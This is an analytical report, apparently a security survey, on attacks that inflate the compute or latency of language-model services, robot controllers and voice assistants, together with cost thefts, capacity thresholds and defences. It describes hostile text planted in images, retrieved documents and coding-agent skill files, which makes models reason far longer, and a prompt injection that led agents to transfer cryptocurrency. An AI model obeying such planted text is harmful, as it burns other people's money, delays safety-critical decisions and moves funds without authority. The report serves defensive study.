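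The researchers tested Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-27B, all released in 2025. They added four hostile texts to 3,000 stored road photographs and asked each model for a one-sentence driving decision. Average response times rose to between 1.15 and 6.96 times normal, depending on the model and the text. The largest slowdown was on Gemma3, which they had also used to develop the texts. The highest average on the other two models was 3.11 times normal. Long text about an unrelated subject made almost no difference, so an ordinary sign is unlikely to cause the problem.

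In one example, a model wrote 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds when the picture contained unrelated text, and 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds when it contained hostile text. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 114 metres during the first response and 660 metres during the second. Even the faster response would be far too slow for steering in traffic, so a model this slow could only be useful for decisions that can wait.

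Some delays were much longer than the averages. In the slowest 5% of attacked queries, the added delay was at least 30 seconds for Kimi-VL, 37 for Gemma3 and 70 for Qwen3-VL. The averages also depend on which pictures are used and how the average is calculated. On a subset of 100 pictures, with a different averaging method, one text slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75.

In a small physical test, the researchers printed an attack text on a sheet of A3 paper and placed it about two metres from a camera mounted on a small robotic vehicle in an office. With live images, Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long as normal, Qwen3-VL 2.06 times and Gemma3 2.03 times. The researchers ran the models on A100 server GPUs and repeated each measurement three times in one unchanging scene. They didn't test whether the vehicle failed a task, stopped too late or hit anything.

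### What a vehicle does while it waits

Even without an attack, late decisions can leave a simulated car stuck or lead to a collision. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simulated car repeated its previous command whenever its model missed a deadline. One model, ORION, needed about 1.02 seconds per decision. With no deadline, it completed 97% of its routes. With deadlines of 0.5 or 0.2 seconds, it missed all 36,000 deadlines and never left the starting point. Another model kept driving and collided, while a third was fast enough to drive as it had without a deadline.

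Outdated camera images did less harm than late commands. The researchers froze the images for up to one or three seconds at a time but let the software keep reacting to current data about the car itself. The share of routes with a collision hardly changed for three of the four models, but rose from 7% to as much as 20% for the fourth. The harm therefore depends heavily on which parts of the system keep working during the delay. According to *VLALagBench* (2026), a new set of tests for robot models, the speed needed for a task to succeed is still poorly understood.

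### Earlier attacks on cameras and laser scanners

Researchers had already slowed down driving software that uses no language model. Many of these attacks make an object detector report hundreds or thousands of nonexistent objects, which overloads the later steps that filter objects or track them between images. The SlowTrack attack slowed a full camera pipeline about 28-fold. Gu and colleagues report that it caused crashes in about 95% of cases in closed-loop simulation, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. However, in a later measurement it also reduced the tracker's accuracy score from 57 to 1, so delay may not explain all the crashes.

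Other attacks worked through the vehicle's sensors or communications. One used a projector to create false objects and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, with collisions in 97% of simulated drives. SlowLiDAR slowed six systems that detect objects with laser scanners. Another attack sent hostile messages from one vehicle to another and raised processing time above three seconds per image on a real vehicle testbed.

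A re-test by Monteuuis and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues discuss, casts doubt on how practical some of the camera attacks are. It covered four attacks on 15 versions of a widely used detector, and the attacks did not carry over between versions or model sizes. On a GPU, the detectors could not produce enough false objects to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

These results show that slow perception can be dangerous, but the measured slowdowns are weak evidence about language models, because a detector's extra work depends on the number of objects it finds, while a language model's depends mainly on the number of tokens it writes. A limit on objects is fairly easy to choose, since a road scene contains only so many, but a limit on tokens is harder because a legitimate question may need a long answer. The defences also differ, since software that removes fine pixel patterns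 from an image may leave the text on a sign readable.

Attacks on language models don't always work when delivered through a camera. When Han and colleagues put hostile prompts from *ThinkTrap* into pictures, their three models took 0.94 to 1.03 times as long as normal.

### Live voice assistants

A voice assistant's most important deadline is when it should start speaking. Gu and colleagues call an assistant unusable if it takes thirty seconds to begin responding. After that, it can generate text slowly. *EnerInfer* cites an average listening speed of 3.3 tokens a second, and even the Raspberry Pi generates twice that. Tummalapalli and colleagues consider the Pi too slow for dialogue because a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds. But a person would need about two and a half minutes to listen to that reply, so an assistant that speaks while it generates could keep up with the listener.

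Hidden reasoning causes more trouble because the user hears nothing until it ends. An assistant on the iPhone that reasons for 50 tokens before it speaks is silent for a little over a second. If hostile text in a message or web page makes it reason for 1,000 tokens, the silence lasts 25 seconds on a cool phone and 42 seconds on a hot one.

An attacker could also slow the steps before and after the language model. Gu and colleagues cite attacks that made speech recognition take up to 40 times as long and speech synthesis up to 5 times as long. These tests measured each component separately, so they don't show how long a user would wait in a real conversation.

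### Fallbacks and their own delays

A device can stop a slow model and switch to a smaller one, but it has to switch early enough for the smaller model to finish. If the delivery robot's backup needs 1.5 seconds, the robot must stop the main model after 3.5 seconds. The main model can write 60 tokens in that time instead of 90, so the robot will discard some legitimate answers that would have arrived in time. The backup also has to be in memory already, since loading a model on the Raspberry Pi's Hailo chip took almost 12 seconds. If both models share a hot processor, the backup will be slow as well.

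A robot can begin a safe stop almost at once, without a language model. Stopping may prevent a collision, but it takes the robot out of service, which may be all the attacker wanted. It can also be dangerous, for instance in a lane of moving traffic. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes a more flexible approach, in which the robot keeps a safe alternative available while the model reasons.

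A cloud service is faster but depends on a network connection. In *HybridInfer*, a phone generated 14 to 20 tokens a second when cool. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, generated 90 to 97 tokens a second in the cloud, after about half a second's wait for the first token. At that speed, the robot's ordinary 40-token decision would take about one second and the inflated 800-token decision about nine, so the inflated decision would still miss the robot's deadline.

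Sending difficult inputs to the cloud can also slow responses for other users. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on image-recognition devices that send an image to a larger cloud model when their own prediction has low confidence. Slightly altering the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to nearly 100%. In simulations of a cloud service already close to capacity, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests took 2.3 to 12.8 times as long.

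## Who pays, and has this happened outside the laboratory?

The person who sends an inflated query often doesn't pay for it, so how a service charges affects what an attacker can gain and who is likely to notice.

### One inflated answer under three arrangements

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens. At that price, an ordinary answer of 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning, would cost 5 cents. If a hostile input made the answer 10 times longer, it would cost 50 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of reading the prompt.

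| How the service charges | Who pays the extra 45 cents | What an attacker pays for the query |
|---|---|---|
| By the token | The sender | The full 50 cents |
| Flat subscription or free tier | The provider | Nothing beyond any subscription fee |
| Application built on another company's model | The application's owner | Whatever the application charges, often nothing |

With per-token pricing, an attacker who sends 10,000 inflated queries from their own account pays $5,000, and the provider earns money on every token. Such an attack can still slow the service for other users, but it is an expensive way to do so.

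With a flat fee, the provider's real loss is smaller than 45 cents, because the list price includes a profit margin that providers don't publish. But at list prices, a $20 monthly subscription would cover 400 ordinary answers and only 40 inflated ones. Liu and colleagues note that subscribers mostly face limits on the number of requests, not on tokens, and they consider an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts. They also cite a remark by OpenAI's chief executive that even a harmless habit, users' politeness to ChatGPT, was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

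The owner of an application is worse off than the provider. A shop with a free support chatbot, for example, pays the model's list price for every token and earns nothing from the visitor. A thousand hostile queries a day would add $450 to its daily bill, or $13,500 a month. If the reasoning uses up the output cap before the visible answer begins, the owner may also pay for an empty reply.

The added cost depends as much on the model as on the attack. At Kumar and colleagues' prices, the same tenfold increase adds 9 cents per query on GPT-5 ($10 per million output tokens) and $2.43 on GPT-5.5 Pro ($270 per million).

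### When the attacker is neither customer nor provider

An attacker who plants text for other people's assistants to retrieve needs no account and pays nothing per query. Whoever normally pays for the query also pays for the extra computation.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on nine reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. They added an unrelated task to the reference text that came with each question, then compared the number of reasoning tokens with and without the added task. They used 100 factual questions from FreshQA, which they paired with long Wikipedia articles, and 100 questions from SQuAD, which come with short passages.

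| Model | FreshQA: reasoning tokens under attack | Increase | SQuAD: reasoning tokens under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 | 13-fold | 7,440 | 46-fold |
| o3-mini | 2,180 | 4-fold | 4,900 | 35-fold |
| o4-mini | 3,680 | 9-fold | 3,310 | 36-fold |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 | 6-fold | 2,940 | 20-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 | 6-fold | 4,450 | 20-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 | 13-fold | 6,120 | 39-fold |
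| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 | 5-fold | 2,870 | 20-fold |
| Grok | 10,590 | 11-fold | 11,730 | 27-fold |
| Mistral | 3,600 | 3-fold | 3,490 | 13-fold |

The planted task took o1 about 7,000 tokens on both FreshQA and SQuAD. The proportional increase is much larger on SQuAD because o1 normally uses only 160 reasoning tokens there, compared with 570 on FreshQA. On a third set, made up of stories that require several steps of reasoning, the increases ranged from almost nothing to 12-fold.

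Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. On FreshQA, GPT-5's fell from 84% to 80%, while o1's rose from 91% to 95%. Accuracy changed more in some cases, such as on one group of 50 stories, where Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66%.

The bill grows less than the reasoning because the customer also pays for input. With GPT-5's token counts and GPT-5.4's March 2026 prices ($2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), a FreshQA question costs 2.8 cents normally and 7.4 cents under attack. The sixfold increase in reasoning makes the query only 2.7 times as expensive because the Wikipedia articles in the input account for most of the normal cost. A SQuAD question goes from 0.3 cents to 4.6 cents, about 15 times as much.

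Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. But they don't report how many tokens Fable 5 uses without an attack, so it may just reason more on every question. The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. Under attack, GPT-5 used more tokens than the older o3-mini on FreshQA but 40% fewer on SQuAD.

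The rise in price is also smaller than the paper suggests. It compares $50 for Fable 5 with $3 for Claude 3.7, but Claude 3.7 cost $3 for input and $15 for output. Even so, the reasoning in an attacked FreshQA query would cost about 20 cents with Fable 5 and less than 3 cents with Claude 3.7.

The researchers also tested three coding agents on small programming projects. They put the hostile text in a project's description, its code or a "skill" file, which holds instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. All the finished programs passed their tests, but reasoning tokens rose about fourfold in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, 1.1- to 2.8-fold in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 10- to 13-fold in OpenCode with Kimi K2.6.

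Counting only reasoning tokens underestimates the extra output an attack can cause in some agents. A tampered skill file raised Claude Code's output from about 2,500 to 10,500 tokens because agents wrote extra files to solve the planted task. Increases can be much larger when agents take longer chains of actions. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a laboratory study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which runaway tool calls made a query up to 658 times as expensive while the agent still completed its task.

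### Denial of wallet and unbounded consumption

"Denial of wallet" is an older term from cloud computing. The security company Palo Alto Networks explains that many cloud services add machines automatically when demand rises, so an attack that would once have crashed a website may instead leave it running and produce an enormous bill. The term refers to this financial harm, whether the attacker causes it with many cheap requests or a few expensive ones.

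OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines denial of wallet more narrowly, as a high volume of operations that exploits pay-per-use pricing. It lists "Resource-Intensive Queries" separately, and these are the closest match to compute-inflating attacks. The category covers any application that lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". It includes oversized inputs and attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, though such copying need not make any single query use more compute. According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, OWASP created the category by expanding an earlier entry on denial of service.

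MITRE, an American non-profit, classifies these attacks slightly differently in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *Cost Harvesting* category covers any deliberate attempt to raise a victim's AI costs, whether through many simple queries, a few complex ones or hostile text that makes an agent waste resources. If the attacker wants the computing power for their own purposes, MITRE calls the attack resource hijacking instead.

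These broad labels make incident reports hard to interpret. A security company can correctly report "unbounded consumption" or "cost harvesting" even when every query was ordinary.

### Stolen access raises the number of queries

Most of the large AI bills that have made the news came from stolen credentials. The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for this, and its *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) defines it as using stolen credentials to gain access to a victim's language model. The thief sends queries that the victim pays for. In the load formula, the number of requests N rises sharply, while the cost multiplier M can stay at 1.

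The sums can be very large for a small company. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on Google's models. In two days in February 2026, someone using their stolen API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) ran up $82,000 in charges. By November, Google was warning that such thefts had produced more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026).

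The security company CrowdStrike investigated a case from May 2026 in which an attacker used a stolen account to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second (*2026 Threat Hunting Report*, 2026). Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, adds that many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's own customers. These requests varied in length and went to several models, as one would expect from ordinary use.

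CrowdStrike also found that cost harvesting was the most common technique in the "impact" part of MITRE's catalogue between July 2025 and June 2026. This is not clear evidence of compute-inflating attacks, because the label also covers attacks that rely on sheer volume. The case Shivam describes was one of these.

### No confirmed attack on a commercial service

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker deliberately making a working language-model service use more compute per query. Researchers have done this to commercial systems, including Microsoft's translator in 2020 and the models in *OverThink*, but only in tests. A copy of MITRE's catalogue from April 2026, insidejob's *Resource-Intensive Queries*, rates the technique as "feasible", which it defines as theoretically possible but not publicly demonstrated. Researchers had demonstrated it many times in the laboratory by then,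 so the rating makes sense only if it refers to attacks on real services.

Incidents that resemble denial of wallet turn out to be something else. For example, the AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker tricked two AI agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a crypto wallet, and the theft didn't depend on extra computation.

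A runaway bill can occur without an attacker. *'Genuine accident': Slash employee accidentally burns $81,000 in AI credits* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes one such case, with a bill almost as large as the one from the stolen Gemini key.

Ordinary popularity can also overload a service. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, a surge of users arrived and the service failed repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues treat this as overload without an attacker, made worse by the company underestimating how much computation the model's reasoning would need. DeepSeek did report "large-scale malicious attacks" late that month and temporarily restricted new registrations. It didn't say that the attackers had made individual queries require more computation, so this isn't a confirmed compute-inflating attack either.

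### Are such attacks rare or unrecognised?

The lack of cases may be because criminals have easier options. Thieves can resell stolen access to people who want cheap answers from good models, and inflated queries would reduce their profit by using more of the stolen capacity for each answer. Somebody who only wants to cause damage can send a flood of plain requests without studying a particular model's behavior or revising the attack whenever the provider updates the model. At the rate in CrowdStrike's case, an attacker can send 20 times as many requests more easily than make each one 20 times as expensive.

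This could change if providers limit volume more strictly. Throttling ended the initial burst of 200,000 requests, and an attacker who can send only a few requests has more reason to make each one use more compute. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* notes that such requests may also be harder to detect.

The other possibility is that attacks happen but victims mistake them for heavy use. The best evidence that such mistakes occur comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of its API keys and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR's staff missed it because they were used to running huge evaluations and seeing odd error messages, their dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had exceeded the rate limit, and the model's developer had given them the credits for free, so no bill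 arrived.

That was a theft of access, and METR doesn't say whether the individual queries were unusually expensive. But if experts on AI risk can overlook $600,000 of usage, a company with less experience could easily miss a modest increase in the cost per query. The extra reasoning is usually hidden, and nobody has a reason to investigate when the answer is correct.

Planted text would be especially hard to recognise because the cost is spread over many victims. Suppose assistants retrieve a hostile page 10,000 times a day and use 3,900 reasoning tokens each time. At Fable 5's price, the total is $1,950 a day, but each retrieval costs its victim only about 20 cents.

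Companies may also recognise an attack and keep quiet. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a security newsletter, notes that people share stories of attacks on AI systems in private forums but little reaches the public. It describes 80,469 probing sessions from two internet addresses over eleven days, starting in late December 2025. Their purpose seemed to be to find misconfigured servers that would give free access to commercial models. Outside researchers saw this activity because it reached decoy servers they had set up, but they have no comparable view of the queries inside a provider's own service.

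Providers do catch some unusual use. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, apparently so that somebody could copy the model's abilities. Providers would probably notice a compute-inflating attack of that size too, so it is likely that large attacks on major providers really are rare. The economics of stolen access give a good reason why. This reasoning applies less to small attacks, or to planted text that costs each victim a few cents.

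Usage records that include the average number of tokens per request could help tell these cases apart. Neither METR's account nor the published details of the CrowdStrike case give that figure, so even the known thefts could have included some inflated queries.

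## How large must the increase be to matter?

The increase in compute needed to cause harm depends on how much spare capacity or time the system had before the attack and how many of its queries are hostile. A twentyfold increase can go unnoticed on a service using half its capacity, while a 50% increase can ruin a live voice conversation.

### When a service runs out of capacity

By the load formula, an attack raises utilisation from ρ to ρ(1 + f(M − 1)). The service reaches its limit when this equals 1, which gives the break-even multiplier:

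M* = 1 + (1/ρ − 1) / f

At 70% utilisation, the spare capacity is 0.3/0.7, or 43% of the normal work. If one request in a hundred is hostile, each hostile request must add the work of 43 ordinary requests to its own to use up that capacity, so M* is about 44.

| Utilisation before the attack | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,001 | 101 | 21 | 11 |
| 70% | 430 | 44 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
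| 90% | 112 | 12 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

These figures assume that hostile requests replace ordinary ones. If hostile requests are added to the usual traffic instead, the thresholds at 70% utilisation fall to 42 for a 1% share and 3.9 for a 10% share. At 90% utilisation and a 10% share, the threshold falls to 1, so the attacker could fill the service with ordinary requests.

An attacker needs far fewer requests to reach a 1% share of traffic on a small service than on a large one. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) presents records from a platform that hosts 9,174 models and handled 6.12 billion requests in the year to April 2026. That is about 17 million a day, so an attacker would have needed to send about 170,000 a day to make up 1% of them. But many of the models received little traffic. On a model with its own hardware and 1,000 requests a day, ten hostile requests a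 day would make up 1%.

Average utilisation also understates a service's exposure at busy times. Nixon and colleagues found that most models received their requests in bursts, and that busy periods tended to persist. If a service averages 70% utilisation but reaches 90% in the afternoon, the threshold for a 1% share drops from 44 to 12 during those hours. Load was also uneven between machines running the same model, and the imbalance grew as the platform used fewer machines. An attack could therefore overload one machine while the fleet as a whole still had spare capacity.

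### Delay arrives before the limit

An attack noticeably slows answers well before the service reaches capacity. If all running requests share the hardware equally, as in the rough model of continuous batching, an ordinary answer takes twice as long once the multiplier is halfway between 1 and M*. At 70% utilisation with 1% hostile requests, a multiplier of 22 doubles the time. At 40 the answer takes ten times as long, and at 44 the queue begins to grow without limit. On a server that handles one request at a time, a multiplier of 11 doubles the time.

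Memory can run out before computing power does. The single-GPU example had a cache for 180,000 tokens, and the ordinary load filled about 4,000 of them at 40% utilisation. If 1% of requests were hostile, average demand for the cache would exceed its size at a multiplier of about 66, while computing power would run out at 151. If 10% were hostile, computing power would run out first, at 16.

Whether a delay matters also depends on what people will put up with. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks to do with GPT-4o, and held back the first token of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The share who noticed a delay depended on the wait and the type of task:

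| Wait for the first token | Noticed a delay, writing tasks | Noticed a delay, advice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 29% | 24% |
| 9 seconds | 61% | 73% |
| 20 seconds | 80% | 83% |

The longer waits had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, and average frustration stayed between 10 and 17 on a 100-point scale. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as slightly more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did. However, the participants were paid to finish the tasks, and each had the same delay every time. Customers who can close the window may be less patient, especially if a service that usually answers in one second takes 20.

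Ordinary variation in response times can also hide a moderate slowdown, leaving users unable to tell an attack from a normal delay. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured how long users of a chat tool waited for the first text from two commercial models. With streaming, the median wait was between 0.55 and 2.04 seconds, depending on the model and conditions, but in the worst case 5% of waits lasted 20 seconds or more.

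Once text starts to appear, readers tolerate even more slowdown. *EnerInfer* cites an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second, so a service that normally produces 50 tokens a second could slow down tenfold before the reader caught up with it. Hidden reasoning and agents' tool calls have no such margin, because the user has to wait for them to finish.

### What providers promise

Technical targets allow less delay than most people would tolerate. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs speed tests for AI hardware, requires 99% of first tokens to arrive within 1.5 to 3 seconds in its tests of two large reasoning models. The time per output token must stay within 15 milliseconds in the interactive tests and 80 milliseconds in the others.

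Even these limits can miss serious harm to a few users. In the LoopLLM test by Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University, the slowest 1% of a DeepSeek model's ordinary users waited more than 50 seconds on average, but the server would still have met every first-token limit.

Commercial guarantees allow even larger slowdowns. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, a faster service at a higher price, promises more than 50 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 and more than 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but lists no speed guarantee for any GPT-6 model. It does promise 99.9% uptime for all of them, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Microsoft calculates its speed targets from the median request in each five-minute period, so an attack that badly delayed a tenth of requests might not change the median.

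Even a small increase can make a service miss its guaranteed speed if the attack slows every request on a machine. A slowdown as large as Engorgio's on Qwen3-8B (from 35 to 48 milliseconds per token) would cut a service's speed from 60 tokens a second to about 44, below a guarantee of 50.

Live speech leaves the least room for delay. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes health-care voice agents with targets of about 500 milliseconds to the first token and about a second to audible speech. Recognising the caller's speech and producing the agent's voice take another 250 to 500 milliseconds. The model can therefore take at most 1.5 times its planned 500 milliseconds, and it has no slack when the other steps take 500 milliseconds.

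### Batteries and deadlines

The threshold for a battery has the same form as the one for a server. Let u be the share of a full charge that the assistant normally uses in a day, and s the share left over at bedtime. The phone no longer lasts the day when

M > 1 + s / (f × u)

*EnerInfer* cites a test in which a phone running at full speed answered about 500 prompts on one charge. At that rate, 50 prompts a day use 10% of the battery. If everything else on the phone uses 60%, then 30% is left.

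| Hostile answers out of 50 | Multiplier at which the battery runs out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 151 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 50 | 4 |

Typical answers in *EnerInfer*'s tests had 200 to 250 tokens, so the middle row means five answers of about 7,000 tokens each. A single answer would need about 34,000. If the phone stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens, one hostile message could not empty the battery by bedtime, but five could. For a user who normally goes to bed with 5% left, five hostile answers could empty the battery with a multiplier of only 6.

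A phone becomes uncomfortably hot to hold long before its battery runs out. In a stress test with a small Qwen model, a phone that was already at 37°C passed the 42°C comfort limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens, about three times the length of a typical answer.

The break-even formula becomes the deadline threshold given earlier if ρ is the share of the available time that the device normally uses, and f is the share of that time spent in the stage under attack. The delivery robot's limit was 2.25 because it normally uses half of its available time. If it normally used 90%, any output more than 1.14 times its normal length would make the decision late. The number of attacks doesn't affect this threshold, because one late decision can cause an accident. Unlike a server, which can offset one request that takes a lot of compute with a hundred that take little, a robot can't use the time it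 saved on earlier decisions.

### The same attack can be a 1.6-fold or a 46-fold increase

Every threshold so far compares a hostile query with an ordinary one, and researchers choose very different ordinary queries. In the *ReasoningBomb* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that hostile prompts made ten models write 18,759 tokens on average. The increase depends on the comparison:

| Ordinary queries | Average output (tokens) | Increase under attack |
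|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.6-fold |
| Everyday-reasoning puzzles (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4-fold |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16-fold |
| All requests in Nixon and colleagues' records | 412 | 46-fold |

The paper's claim of six to seven times the normal output is based on the average of the two middle rows. The last row comes from a different set of models, so it is only a rough guide to what the attack would do on that platform.

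The spread is even wider for individual models. Kimi K2 generated 48 tokens on the average factual question and 2,688 under attack, a 56-fold increase, but it generated even more, 3,325, on the average mathematics problem without an attack. For Claude 4.5, the increase was 62-fold over the factual questions and 2.6-fold over the mathematics problems.

The baseline in the load formula should be the average request on the service under attack, with the same model and settings. A median is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect the long requests that account for much of the computation. In Nixon and colleagues' records, the median output fell below 100 tokens by early 2026. Relative to that median, the same attack would look like an almost 190-fold increase. *FineServe* (2026), another study of commercial traffic, also found that most outputs had no more than 300 tokens, whatever the task.

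The computation a request needs also depends on its input. The average request on that platform contained about 5,800 input tokens, 14 times as many as it produced. OpenAI's Fast mode charges $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. If those prices reflect the relative computation needed, making the output 20 times as long multiplies the computation for the whole request by only about 6. The figure rises to about 18 if the server can reuse all of the input from an earlier request, which cuts the price of that input by 95%. A service at 70% utilisation with 5% hostile requests becomes overloaded when each hostile request needs more than 9.6 times the normal computation, so a twentyfold increase in output would overload it if all the input is reused, but not if none is.

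Some published ratios do not compare the attack with an ordinary query. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides the output length by the length of the model's context window and reports a factor of 2.70 for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. On a model with a 4,096-token window, that would mean about 11,000 tokens, or 27 times the platform average. On a current model with a million-token window and a cap of 128,000 output tokens, the factor could never exceed 0.13, however much harm the attack did.

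### How the output cap sets the worst case

No request's output can exceed the cap, so the largest possible M, ignoring the input, is the cap divided by the average output. This maximum rises in proportion to the cap, which providers have raised a lot. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cap of 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and 128,000 for all its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists 128,000.

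With an average output of 412 tokens and 70% utilisation, the caps compare as follows:

| Output cap (tokens) | Largest multiplier | Share of requests at the cap that would fill the service |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 32,000 | 78 | 1 in 180 |
| 128,000 | 311 | 1 in 720 |

These are worst cases, and most attacks don't reach them. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens in the *ReasoningBomb* tests, so raising the cap from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens would probably have made little difference. Nemotron 3 averaged 32,530 under one version of the attack, close to the cap in that experiment, and might have generated many more tokens under a higher cap.

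Difficult reasoning and large coding tasks need such long outputs, so providers have a reason to allow them. A service with a narrower purpose can set a much lower cap. For example, an MLCommons test caps article summaries at 10,240 tokens. The summaries average 1,250 tokens, so an attack could make one at most about 8 times the average length.

A cap on output tokens gives less protection when the model runs as an agent, because the cap applies to each request and a task involves many requests. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that an average response took about eight steps, with tool calls in between. If every step ran to a 128,000-token cap, the response would contain more than a million output tokens. In ordinary use, the median step had 252 tokens with Claude and 184 with OpenAI's Codex.

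A given attack matters less when legitimate requests already require long answers. If the *ReasoningBomb* prompts made up a tenth of the traffic on a service whose ordinary requests resembled the competition mathematics problems, they would raise utilisation from 90% to only 95%. The same share of traffic on a service that answered short factual questions would require more than twice the available capacity. The provider of the mathematics service has already paid for hardware that can handle long answers, and even an output of 128,000 tokens would be only 11 times that service's average. The hostile queries would still waste electricity, but they would account for a smaller share of a much higher total.

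### Which published increases carry the most weight

Duration matters most once an attack passes the break-even point. If 10% of the requests to a service at 70% utilisation are hostile, with a multiplier of 8, work arrives 19% faster than the hardware can do it. After ten minutes the backlog is almost two minutes of work, which takes about six minutes to clear once the attack stops. After an hour, the backlog is more than 11 minutes. Below the break-even point, a longer attack uses more energy, but the delay levels off.

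Ranking the published results by attacker share, spare capacity and duration gives a very different order from ranking them by the size of the increase. The order below is a judgement because the studies measured different things.

| Rank | Attack | Published increase | Reasons for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturating one GPU's memory | Up to 742-fold in other users' first-token wait | Measured on ordinary users with modern software, and lasts while the attacker keeps the memory full. Eight GPUs removed most of the effect. |
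| 2 | Signs in front of a robot's camera | 2.0- to 4.7-fold in response time | Affects every decision while the sign is in view. No test has shown an accident. |
| 3 | Text planted in documents (*OverThink*) | 3- to 46-fold in reasoning tokens | Lasts while the text stays online and costs the attacker nothing per query, but probably reaches a small share of traffic. |
| 4 | *ReasoningBomb* prompts | 1.6- to 16-fold in output, by baseline | At 70% utilisation, needs about 3% of requests on a service for factual questions and 75% on one for competition mathematics. |
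| 5 | Runaway tool calls | Up to 658-fold in cost | One request in 1,500 could fill a service at 70%, but the figure is a maximum from a laboratory. |
| 6 | Text planted in code (*DRAINCODE*) | 1.5- to 16-fold in energy | The attacked outputs had fewer than 1,000 tokens on average in the two tests at either end of this range. |
| 7 | Altered sentences for translation models | About 30-fold in battery drain, 6,000-fold in response time | Both systems are old, and neither figure has a confirmed cause that would apply to current models. |

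The second-ranked attack has one of the smallest multipliers in the table. But a robot that normally uses half of its time limit would be late if it slowed more than twofold. All three models in the live camera test slowed by more than that, two of them only slightly, and extra servers for other customers would not prevent the delay.

The fifth could deserve a much higher place. If runaway tool calls typically made a task use hundreds of times as much compute, an attacker would need so few requests that limiting their number would hardly help. Measuring the average increase across many tasks, on an agent with its normal spending and step limits, would settle the question better than finding another record maximum.

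## Which defences limit the harm, and at what cost?

A provider can limit how much computation one request uses, how much one customer uses, or how much that use affects other customers. Most of these limits don't identify the attacker, so they also restrict people with good reasons to use a lot of computation.

### Caps, budgets and early stopping

The break-even formula shows how tight an output cap has to be. For a service at 70% utilisation whose answers average 412 tokens, ignoring the compute used to read prompts, the cap must be below about 3,900 tokens (9.57 × 412) to stay within capacity if 5% of requests run to the cap. If 1% do, the limit is about 18,000 tokens. Competition mathematics problems took 11,926 tokens on average in the *ReasoningBomb* tests, so the tighter cap would cut off many of those answers. This would most affect people with hard problems, who may be charged for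 an empty reply.

A cap must also apply before or during the expensive work. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering an expensive stage, from emission caps, which limit only the results leaving it. If a chatbot generates 20,000 hidden reasoning tokens and then trims its visible answer to 300, trimming the answer saves almost no computation. Capping the reasoning tokens as the model generates them does reduce computation.

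Some methods adjust the limit to the question. Zhang and colleagues describe software that sets a reasoning budget based on how hard a query seems, stops the model once it is certain enough, or halts it when its internal activity starts to repeat. Detecting repetition helps against loops but less against overthinking, where the text may keep changing. Researchers designed most of these methods to save money on ordinary questions and did not test them against attackers. The methods can also hurt legitimate users, because a hard question that looks easy may get too small a budget, and a repetition detector may cut off a long, regular table that someone wants.

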